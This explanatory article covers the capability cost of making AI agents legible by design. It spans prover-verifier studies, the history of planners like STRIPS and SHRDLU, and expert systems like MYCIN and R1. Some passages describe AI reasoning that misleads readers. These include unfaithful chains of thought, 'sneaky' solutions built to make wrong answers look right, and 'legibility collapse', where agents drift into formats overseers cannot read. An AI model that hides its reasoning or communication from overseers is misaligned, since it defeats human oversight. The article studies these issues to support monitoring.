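# The capability cost of building AI agents to be legible by design

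## What legibility by design means and how its cost is measured

An AI agent is legible by design when it keeps its goals, plans and reasons in a form that people can read, and acts on that readable form. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. The planning programs of the late 1950s worked from explicit lists of goals, and anyone who printed the list could see what the program was about to do and why. Most agents in use in late 2026 instead make decisions using large neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly.

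Readable designs are easier to check and correct, but they have often performed worse or needed more computing or human labour. These drawbacks are the capability tax. Whether the tax is large enough to keep legible agents out of use is an old question, and the evidence is mixed. Some comparisons show a large tax, some show none, and some show a gain.

An agent here is a program that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning how to make progress on a task, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and starting again. Chess engines and self-driving cars also have such loops, but most new agents are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece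 of a word. It writes by repeating this prediction, adding each result to its input before making the next. Other software turns the model's writing into actions, such as searching the web or changing a file, and feeds the results back to the model.

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. Writing it often improves the answer, and the text looks like a readable record of the model's reasons. But *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that this text can mislead readers, and that they should rely on it only if it also reflects the model's underlying reasoning.

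### Legibility and its neighbours

Suppose an AI agent rejects an insurance claim, and its record reads "policy lapsed on 3 March, accident on 9 April, reject." If the agent is legible by design, it used that record to make its decision. If someone changes the lapse date in the record to 3 May and lets the agent continue from there, it will pay the claim.

An explanation added afterwards can display the same line, but one process makes the decision and another writes the account, so correcting the date does not change the rejection. *limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes human reasoning similarly, saying that a conclusion may rest mainly on trained intuition while the mind supplies a plausible argument for it. Such an explanation may still be useful, and even accurate, but how well it reads is not evidence of its accuracy.

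Auditability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what an agent did and on what grounds. It overlaps with legibility but is not the same thing. An insurer could save every input and every number inside an agent's network and replay its decision on a claim exactly, but a claims manager would still not learn the grounds for it. An agent that works from a readable plan and erases each line as it finishes is legible while it works, but it leaves no plan for an auditor to read afterwards.

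Roboticists use "legible" more narrowly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines a motion as legible if it reveals its goal quickly and clearly to someone watching. Its legibility score is the average probability that the watcher assigns to the true goal over the course of the movement, with more weight on the early part. A predictable motion, by contrast, is one that matches what a watcher who already knows the goal expects.

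Making a robot's motion legible can make it less efficient. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm reaching for one of two adjacent targets. A straight path is efficient and predictable but leaves the goal ambiguous, while a path that curves away from the other target early is less efficient but reveals the goal sooner.

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, applied this idea to symbolic planners, which search for a sequence of actions given a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal. In their benchmarks, more legible plans were generally less efficient. The possible gain in legibility varied between planning domains, and they had to add a balancing term to stop the planner from pursuing legibility regardless of efficiency. All of this concerns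 outward behaviour, however, so a robot controlled by an unreadable network could score higher than a program with a perfectly readable plan.

Legibility can also describe a model's answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a study from OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. A reader must be able to tell a right solution from a wrong one, but the solution need not reflect how the model actually arrived at it.

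### Three tests of a record

An agent is legible by design if a person can read its record, the record is complete, and the record drives the agent's behaviour.

Readability depends on the reader and the time available. Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurately people judged solutions under time pressure, which they note is only one of many possible measures. A plan of ten thousand lines is unreadable in practice, even if its vocabulary is as plain as that of a ten-line plan.

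A complete record contains everything that influenced the decision. If the claims agent also considered the customer's postcode but its record mentions only dates, the record is readable but misleading. Completeness is probably the hardest property to establish, because an omission leaves no trace in the record. Comparing cases helps somewhat. If the agent pays one customer and refuses another, and the two records match in every relevant detail, something missing from the records affected at least one of the decisions.

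Researchers can test the last question directly with the lapse date experiment, in which they edit the record, run the agent again, and see whether it acts differently. The answer may be a matter of degree, with some edits changing the outcome and others not.

An ordinary activity log is readable but does not affect what the agent does. A chain of thought is usually readable, and it can affect the answer because the model uses the text it has written as input, but it is not guaranteed to include everything that influenced the answer.

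### Four forms of the capability tax

The capability tax is what a design gives up for legibility. It can take four forms:

- lost performance at equal computing
- extra computing at equal performance
- human labour
- tasks that the design cannot attempt at all

The gap between a legible agent and an opaque one can be measured as lost performance or as extra computing, and the two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose an opaque agent solves 80% of a set of tasks, while a legible agent solves 74% at the same spending and 80% at three times the spending. The gap is correctly described as either six percentage points or a factor of three. If the basic spending is $1 per attempted task, the opaque agent costs $1.25 per solved task and the legible one about $1.35, a difference of 8%. Raising the legible agent's success rate to 80% brings its cost to $3.75 per solved task. A firm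 that can pass the failed tasks to its staff will care mostly about the 8% difference, but a firm that needs the agent itself to solve 80% must spend three times as much.

Neither figure includes human labour. Many readable designs use rules, goals or formal descriptions that people have to write, and in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s this work became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

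Tasks that the design cannot attempt are even easier to miss, because a benchmark made for the design may leave them out. For example, a symbolic planner cannot attempt a task that nobody has described formally. Suppose the planner can attempt 70% of the tasks and solves 95% of those, while an opaque agent solves 80% of every kind. The planner scores higher on the tasks it can attempt (95% to 80%) but lower on the whole set (66.5% to 80%).

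The term "tax" comes from work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated three kinds:

- A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned one would.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it: researchers' time, computing, pay for people who rate the answers.
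- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready.

Leike preferred to express the performance tax as the extra computing a model needs when it is used. If a model must always produce two answers and keep the better one just to match its rival, its tax is 100%. The legible agent above has a tax of 200%. Human labour falls under Leike's development tax. Delay has no counterpart among the four forms and is worth tracking separately, because a design that takes an extra year to build may face stronger competitors by the time it is released. A narrower, related measure is the monitorability tax, which is the capability or computing that developers give up to keep a model's written reasoning informative.

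A tax can also be negative. Leike observed that alignment training sometimes raised scores on standard benchmarks. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

There is reason to expect legibility to reduce an agent's capability, because much skill is hard to write down. *limits to legibility* likens mastery of a field to a well-trained network that runs opaque computations in the background. An agent that may act only on reasons it can spell out loses whatever it could have done with that kind of judgement. But a written plan can also let a person or a checking program catch an error before the agent acts on it. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

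Kirchner and colleagues made one such measurement on grade-school mathematics. They trained two versions of a language model, the prover. One was rewarded only for correct answers. The other was also rewarded for solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, judged correct. The verifier was trained alongside it to reject "sneaky" solutions, which were written to make wrong answers look right. The version trained only for correctness became accurate, but people working under time pressure found its solutions hard to evaluate. The version trained with the verifier produced solutions that stayed easier to check, but it was less accurate, at 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026), *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap a legibility tax, citing Leike.

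Kim and Lee then nearly eliminated the tax by using two models. They trained one only to solve the problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier could check while keeping the solver's answers. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model that had to be both correct and checkable got 22.3%. That figure may exaggerate the tax because the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of the gap. They ran no tests with human readers.

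For legibility by design, it matters that the translator starts writing only after the solver has reached an answer, so editing the translation would not change the solver's mathematics. In this small experiment, the legibility tax disappeared when the readable text no longer had to determine the answer.

### When a tax is prohibitive

How large a tax is acceptable depends partly on whether the AI system competes for customers. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. In the same post, he allowed for taxes of ten or even a hundred times the base cost for systems that do alignment research, since they would not be competing for customers. If the research would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could still afford.

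AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a related distinction between competing on performance, cost and date. When the world changes slowly, developers have time to get a method right even if it arrives late. In other scenarios, systems compete mostly on performance, and a safe design that performs worse loses.

Whether a legible agent is worth using depends partly on how much its failures cost. In the example of 1,000 tasks, the opaque agent fails 200 times and the legible agent, at the same spend, fails 260 times. If nobody notices the opaque agent's failures in time, all 200 do harm. If a reviewer reads the legible agent's records at $5 a task and catches half of its failures before they do any harm, 130 harmful failures remain. The review therefore costs $5,000 and leaves 70 fewer harmful failures than the opaque agent, so the legible agent is the better choice when a harmful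 failure costs more than about $71. It would be a waste of money for restaurant bookings but would probably pay for itself on large insurance claims. This calculation assumes that the records are good enough for the reviewer to catch half of the failures, and the reviewer would catch fewer if the records left out the postcode.

Regulation can change whether legibility is worth the lost capability. The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision. Reid and colleagues describe legibility as a precondition for operating in many regulated settings, where a cheaper but illegible rival may be unable to take the work. A standard that binds every supplier also spreads the burden evenly, so that no supplier loses customers to a less careful competitor by complying.

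### Legibility in the guidance of 2026

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, expert guidance with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on AI agents that lists legibility among ten principles for managing their risks. The report defines legibility as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making, including its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms accessible to the people who deploy, operate or use the agent and to outsiders it affects. A separate principle, auditability, covers whether anyone can reconstruct the agent's actions.

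The principle demands less than legibility by design because it doesn't require the readable account to drive the agent's behaviour. Its practical advice to developers is to build interfaces that combine plan summaries, tool records and indicators of compliance into a coherent account of each stage, which they could do by adding explanations afterwards. The contributors recognise the danger, citing research in which models' written reasoning did not always match the reasoning behind their answers.

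Reid and colleagues are more open about the trade-off with capability. Many of the controls they recommend depend on people being able to read agents' chains of thought and their messages to one another. Yet agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that humans cannot read, and training for a particular capability can erode legibility. They cite the example of Anthropic's documentation for its model Fable 5, which discusses a tendency towards illegible reasoning after optimisation for performance.

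They also warn of "legibility collapse", in which agents that deal with each other on the open internet drift away from natural language because other formats work better. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it may go unnoticed until an auditor tries to read the messages. They propose requiring each agent to attach a readable justification to its output, but concede that the justification may not be faithful to the actual reasoning. They leave open whether every action and its reasoning must stay legible, or whether tools that interpret the compressed traces would be enough.

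## The first goal-stack planners, 1957 to 1975

The earliest planning programs were readable more or less by accident. Researchers wrote them to solve problems, and a program that breaks a goal into smaller goals has to keep a list of the ones it has not finished. The symbols on that list stood for blocks, boxes and places, so a person could follow it too.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December 1958, is an early account of it. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, found a difference, and chose an action that reduced differences of that kind. If it could not yet take the action, it made the missing conditions its new goal and repeated the process.

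A traveller in London who has to be in Edinburgh tonight could plan in the same way. The difference is distance, which a train reduces, but the traveller has to be at King's Cross to board it. Getting to King's Cross becomes the new goal, and a bus may achieve it. If the traveller writes each new goal above the previous one, the reason for any line is the line below it. A goal stack is a list like this, with the newest goal at the top and each goal removed once achieved.

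### How STRIPS made a plan

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built the planner STRIPS for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It combined the strategy of GPS with a description of the world in formal logic (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). A state of the world is a list of facts, such as "box 1 is at b". Each action has preconditions that must be true before the robot can take it, a delete list of facts that stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. For example, the robot can push a box from m to n only if both are at m. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n.

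The two lists also dealt with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action does not change, which had slowed an earlier planner by Cordell Green. In a technical note on STRIPS, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain that Green's program needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged. After each movement of the robot, the program might have to prove that a box was still where it had been. STRIPS treats any fact not named in an action's lists as staying the same. This saves a great deal of proof and lets a human reader see everything an action does in a few lines.

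In its simplest form, the goal-stack algorithm repeats one step until the stack is empty. It looks at the top item and does one of three things:

- If the item is a goal that is already true, it removes the goal.
- If the item is a goal that is not yet true, it finds an action that would make it true, and puts the action on the stack with the action's preconditions above it.
- If the item is an action, it adds the action to the plan, updates the facts and removes the action from the stack.

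In an example problem with three blocks on a table, block C sits on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is to put A on B. The only action is moving a block, which requires that nothing is on top of it and that its destination is clear. The table always has room.

| Step | Goal stack, newest first | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on B | The goal is false. Adds "move A onto B" and its preconditions. |
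| 2 | A clear; B clear; move A onto B; A on B | A is not clear. Adds "move C to the table" and its precondition. |
| 3 | C clear; move C to the table; A clear; B clear; move A onto B; A on B | C is clear. Removes that goal. |
| 4 | move C to the table; A clear; B clear; move A onto B; A on B | Applies the move. Deletes "C on A"; adds "C on the table" and "A clear". |
| 5 | A clear; B clear; move A onto B; A on B | Both top goals are true. Removes them. |
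| 6 | move A onto B; A on B | Applies the move. Deletes "A on the table" and "B clear"; adds "A on B". |
| 7 | A on B | The goal is true. Removes it, and the stack is empty. |

An auditor who stops the program at step 4 can read down the stack to see why it is about to move C. The move will clear A, which has to be clear before it can go onto B. The stack also determines what the program does. If the auditor replaces the goal at step 1 with "B on A", the program will still move C to the table but will then put B onto A.

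STRIPS itself was more elaborate. It kept a goal list at every branch of a search tree so that it could abandon a bad choice and try another. It chose which branch to work on next using a formula that included the number and type of goals remaining. An auditor would need both the formula and the goal lists to understand why STRIPS tried one option before another.

Its plans were easy to check. In one test, the robot had to turn on a light whose switch it could reach only by standing on a box. The plan was to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push the box to the switch, climb on again and turn on the light. The plan works, but anyone who reads it can see that the first climb is pointless.

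### The Sussman anomaly

A more serious weakness appears when the three-block problem has a second goal. The blocks start in the same position, but now the planner must stack A on B and B on C. Gerald Sussman discussed this case in his thesis *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, and it became known as the Sussman anomaly. Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) explains why starting with either goal leads to a dead end.

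Suppose the planner takes "A on B" first. It moves C to the table and A onto B, as in the table above. It then turns to "B on C", but A is now on top of B, so the planner has to put A back on the table, move B onto C, and then move A onto B again. That makes five moves, although three would have been enough.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner puts B onto C while C is still on A. It must then take B off C and C off A to free A, so once it has put A onto B, B is no longer on C. If it always puts unwanted blocks on the table, the plan takes seven moves. Without a final check that both goals hold, a planner could stop with one of them unmet.

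One remedy is to tidy the plan afterwards. *Blocks World*, course notes from Cardiff University, describes cancelling steps that undo each other. In the five-move plan, moving A onto B and moving it straight back cancel out, leaving the best plan: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The two moves are easy to remove here because they are next to each other.

Later planners, starting with NOAH in the mid-1970s, avoided the mistake by not fixing the order of steps until they had a reason to. A planner of this kind starts with the three moves in no particular order and looks for conflicts:

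- C must go to the table before A moves, because C is on top of A.
- B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because B cannot move with A on top of it.
- C must go to the table before B goes onto C, for the same reason.

Only one order satisfies all three conditions, and it is the best plan. In a larger problem, some steps would not affect each other, so the planner could leave their order open.

The anomaly is sometimes a useful reminder that a readable program can still plan poorly. But the fault came from treating the two goals as independent, and fixing it did not make the plan harder to read. If anything, the plan became more informative, since the planner could now display a reason for every ordering.

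### How SHRDLU answered "why?"

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved toy blocks around a simulated table in response to typed instructions. It could describe its goals in English, whereas with STRIPS a person had to read the goals on the stack. It also answered questions about what it had done.

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) includes a sample conversation in which the user asks SHRDLU why it picked up a green pyramid. SHRDLU answers that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. The user keeps asking why, and SHRDLU replies in turn that it did this to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, and because it was stacking up three blocks. When the user asks "why did you do that?" a final time, SHRDLU answers "because you asked me to".

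When SHRDLU worked on one of its larger goals, it stored an event with a name, a start time, an end time and a reason. The reason was the name of the nearest recorded goal above it in the tree of goals, or a special marker if the goal came directly from the user. To answer "why", SHRDLU looked up the reason and turned it into English, using a small routine for each type of event. To answer "how", it listed the recorded goals underneath.

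SHRDLU does well on readability, the first of the three tests of a record. It answered in ordinary English and kept its answers short by leaving out the detailed hand movements.

SHRDLU's record of its actions was incomplete, however. It stored every occasion on which it put one block on another, but it stored picking up a block only when the user had asked for that. Otherwise, it inferred that it had picked up a block from the fact that it had put the block somewhere. It planned a whole action before moving anything, and if a planned move led to a dead end, it erased the move from the plan. A user could therefore learn why it had made a move but not which other moves it had considered. When a user asked how it had achieved a goal at the lowest level, it replied that it could not analyse how. Winograd hoped that a later program could read its own procedures and explain how it built stacks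 in general.

During planning, SHRDLU's active goals determined what the hand would do, so changing "clear the red cube" to "clear the blue block" would have changed the plan. SHRDLU stored events afterwards, so editing the recorded reason for a finished move would have changed its next answer but not the decision behind the move. The events were therefore a log, but an unusually trustworthy one, because SHRDLU copied the reasons from the goals that had produced the moves rather than constructing a plausible account when the user asked.

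### Why small worlds did not grow into large ones

SHRDLU's table held only a few objects, and planning can get harder very quickly as objects are added. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways: six with all three in one tower, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and one with all three directly on the table. Ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways.

These are the numbers of ways to arrange n blocks in towers. The n blocks can be lined up in n! ways, and cutting the line at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps makes k towers. Dividing by k! removes duplicates, because it does not matter where on the table each tower stands. The total is the sum of C(n − 1, k − 1) × n!/k! over every k from 1 to n, where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the cuts.

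A planner can solve any such problem without visiting all of these arrangements. It can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most 20 moves with ten blocks. But a general planner has this method only if someone supplies it, and most practical problems have no method this simple.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, PSPACE-complete. In propositional STRIPS, every fact is a true-or-false statement with no variables, such as "A is on B". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a fast method that works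 for every case of such a problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

Planning is difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. With 20, it takes 1,048,575, though the description is hardly any longer.

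Simplifying the actions helps less than one might hope. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bylander's result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is still NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. The exact difficulty of this case was still unknown in early 2026.

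Fikes and Nilsson had expected this kind of trouble, warning that STRIPS was unlikely to solve a problem too far beyond its known abilities because it would have too many combinations to search.

### The Lighthill report and the answer to it

In Britain, the gap between toy worlds and useful ones became a funding issue. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of artificial intelligence. His survey appeared with comments by other scientists in what became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

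Lighthill thought that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program's store of knowledge gets larger. He granted that work on table-top worlds had produced ingenious programs, but he thought they succeeded only when their designers had built in substantial human knowledge about the particular problem. According to an overview published with the online edition of his report, it caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

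John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He said that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it, whereas Lighthill had used the word for stored human knowledge. McCarthy conceded that some researchers had been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and that the inventors of GPS and of PLANNER, the programming language behind SHRDLU, had been wrong to think that any problem would fit their systems.

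McCarthy himself complained about legibility, objecting to papers that announced what a program had done without explaining how it worked. He wrote that reports of computer chess tournaments printed the scores as if nobody could look inside the programs, when researchers needed to know why a program had missed the right move.

Later work partly supported McCarthy on the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill had written that a heuristic search needs stored human estimates of how close each state is to the goal. Around 2000, planners such as HSP and FF began to calculate useful estimates automatically. They ignore every action's delete list, so a fact stays true once it becomes true, and estimate how many actions it would take to reach the goal in this easier problem.

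The method works well on the Sussman anomaly. After C has gone to the table, the planner can move either A onto B or B onto C. If it moves A onto B, the easier problem still needs two moves, one to clear B and one to put B onto C. If it moves B onto C, only one move remains. The planner chooses the move with the lower estimate, which avoids the mistake. With heuristics like this, planners solved many large problems that were far beyond those of the 1970s, including some that needed plans hundreds of steps long. Bylander's proof still applies, and these planners still fail on some problems.

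### The cost of search and the cost of legibility

The combinatorial explosion comes from the planning problem itself, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against readable AI. Bylander's result applies to any program that must give the right answer in every case, so replacing the goal stack with an unreadable neural network would not avoid it. A network may be faster if it leaves some cases unsolved or learns shortcuts for the kinds of problem it usually gets. A readable planner can make the same trade-off by using a heuristic.

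The cost of legibility is whatever the readable form adds to this. The timings in Fikes and Nilsson's paper give some idea of it. They tested STRIPS on three tasks in a simulated building:

| Task | Total time | Time spent on proofs | Search steps on the solution path | Search steps in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | 113.1 s | 83.0 s | 13 | 21 |
| Push three boxes together | 66.0 s | 49.6 s | 9 | 9 |
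| Go to another room | 123.0 s | 104.9 s | 11 | 12 |

STRIPS wasted few steps, largely because it considered only actions relevant to a goal on its list. Fikes and Nilsson had dismissed trying every possible action as impractical, so they gave no timings for it. Still, the readable goals probably helped STRIPS, since they guided its search as well as recording it.

STRIPS spent between 73% and 85% of its time on proofs, because it described the world in a rich logical language and needed a theorem prover to find out whether a goal was true. That time was mostly due to the choice of language rather than to legibility. In the blocks example, the planner only has to look for a fact on a list, and the list is easier to read than the logic. Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to the timings, because much of the program ran in a slow, uncompiled form.

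The human labour required was a clearer drawback. For a corridor, four rooms, three boxes and a light switch, the researchers wrote 29 statements about the world and descriptions of seven kinds of action. STRIPS could plan using only this information. If a chair had blocked a doorway and nobody had added it to the list of facts, STRIPS would have planned a route through that doorway anyway.

Some researchers asked why anyone should use a planner when people could program the necessary routines by hand. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any collection of routines is finite, and a robot needs to combine them to do tasks just beyond what its designers provided for.

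## Expert systems and the labour of writing knowledge by hand, 1972 to 1995

STRIPS could plan for its robot once researchers had written 29 statements about a few rooms and boxes. In the 1970s, researchers began to build readable programs for medicine and engineering, where a program may need hundreds or thousands of such statements and only specialists can supply them. These programs, which became known as expert systems, solved problems in a narrow field using knowledge that people had collected from experts and written down. Most stored this knowledge as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match what is currently in the system's memory.

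### How MYCIN reasoned and answered questions

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. It used backward chaining, which starts from the question and works back to the evidence. To identify a bacterium, MYCIN looked up the rules that could establish an identity and checked their conditions one at a time. If the truth of a condition had not yet been determined, determining it became the new goal, much as achieving a missing precondition did in STRIPS. When the rules could not settle a goal, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

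Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show part of a consultation in which MYCIN was trying to apply its Rule 37. The rule has four conditions:

- The organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain).
- It is shaped like a rod.
- It is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
- The patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

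If all four conditions hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, not a probability, and expresses how strongly the experts would believe the conclusion if the conditions were definitely true. When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. In this consultation, the weakest condition was that the organism was facultative, which had a certainty of 0.8, so Rule 37 would support its conclusion at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A second rule supporting the same conclusion at 0.5 would close half of the remaining gap to 1, giving 0.82.

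When MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed Rule 37, separating the three conditions it had already established from the one still in question, and explained that the rule would help determine the organism's category. A second WHY moved up to the next goal, showing that the category would help identify the organism through Rule 3. The HOW command moved back down the chain of reasoning to show how MYCIN had established a fact. It cited Rule 27 for the finding that the organism was facultative, and showed that the doctor had supplied the Gram stain result in answer to question 11.

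MYCIN's explanations were close to its actual reasoning. Its developers wrote the rules using a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so the doctor saw a translation of the rule that the program was running. MYCIN also kept a record of the rules that had failed and the condition that each one failed on, whereas SHRDLU erased its abandoned moves. However, MYCIN could not read the code that selected and applied its rules, so programmers built their own knowledge of that code into the explanation routines. If somebody had changed the code without updating the routines, some explanations would have been wrong.

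### The blinded evaluation

This mattered largely because MYCIN's advice was good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases that a physician unfamiliar with its methods had selected from hospital records. For each case, they collected recommendations from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, along with the treatment the patient had received.

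Eight specialists from other institutions then judged whether each prescription was acceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
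| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN was evidently about as good as the specialists. Its lead over the highest-rated one was only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, which is too small to show that it was better. Its score of 65% was better than it sounds, because the judges often disagreed with each other. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

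The treatment actually given also covered every treatable pathogen, but partly by using more drugs. The patients' own doctors prescribed two or three antimicrobials in eight of the cases, six of which needed only one drug or none. MYCIN was more selective. Yu and colleagues attributed its performance partly to its detailed rules and systematic approach, since information about a rare disease stays in the program once somebody has entered it.

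The program matched specialists in a difficult part of medicine while working from readable rules, which is good evidence that legibility did not greatly reduce its accuracy. But the evaluation compared it only with people, and an unreadable program might have done better still. Measuring the loss in capability directly would require testing such a program on the same task.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

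The main drawback of expert systems was the human labour they required. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that an intelligent program gets its power mainly from what it knows about its field and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits him with the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of turning an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. If Feigenbaum was right, the speed of this work would limit what expert systems could do. He came to call knowledge acquisition the field's critical bottleneck.

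The work was slow partly because experts cannot list everything they know. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University found this when he built R1, a program that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recounts that he gave R1 some orders and showed the results to experienced staff. When they spotted a mistake, they could explain what R1 should have done, and they usually mentioned several related exceptions. The experts swore they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the job, so he wrote those parts as ordinary code. They were mistaken, and his team later replaced the code with rules.

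### R1 at Digital Equipment

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components for its VAX computers, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where its components, about 90 of them, would go. R1, which Digital later renamed XCON, started with the order and built the configuration step by step. At each step, it compared all its rules with the current partial configuration and applied one that matched. It rarely had to search, because the rules usually contained enough knowledge to determine the next step.

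Digital had already tried three times to automate this task with conventional programs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attribute the failures at least partly to a technology that gave programmers no way to state the knowledge explicitly. The programmers found it hard to understand how the parts of the program interacted, or to change it as they learned more. Legibility was probably a gain at this stage, since an explicit rule base succeeded where less readable programs had failed.

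McDermott's prototype took about three person-months and could configure simple orders with 250 rules. He guessed that this was half the knowledge it needed, but it needed about 750 rules by September 1979, so handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Digital then had six experts check R1's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and recommended putting R1 to use.

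R1 had more trouble in regular use. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 processed. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and false alarms. If each report concerned a different order, the first three groups, which were faults in R1's rules or data, affected roughly 24% of orders. Many people at Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right by then.

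The usual remedy was to add rules. The counts below for 1979 and 1980 are McDermott's. Those for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which apparently draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott.

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
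| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Published counts of the rules differ slightly. Bobrow and colleagues gave about 3,500 in 1986, which may have been out of date. But all the accounts describe rapid growth, and by 1987 Digital had to change about half of the rules every year as its products changed. With 6,200 rules, that is about 12 changes every working day.

The number of rules in R1 fell in 1980, when McDermott's team spent four person-months rewriting it in a newer version of its rule language. The rewritten system had a third fewer rules, although it could do more. The team removed about 150 rules by cutting redundancy, finding better generalisations and simplifying R1's strategies. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted rule base that is harder for its maintainers to understand. He expected R1 to need rewriting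 more than once.

This is a problem for readability, the first of the three tests of a record. Each rule in R1 was an if-then statement that a trained person could read, but it was much harder to predict what thousands of them would do together. When two rules matched, for example, R1 gave priority to the more specialised one. A maintainer could therefore add a rule that overrode an older one in certain cases without editing the older rule. To know whether a rule would fire, a reader had to know which other rules might fire first.

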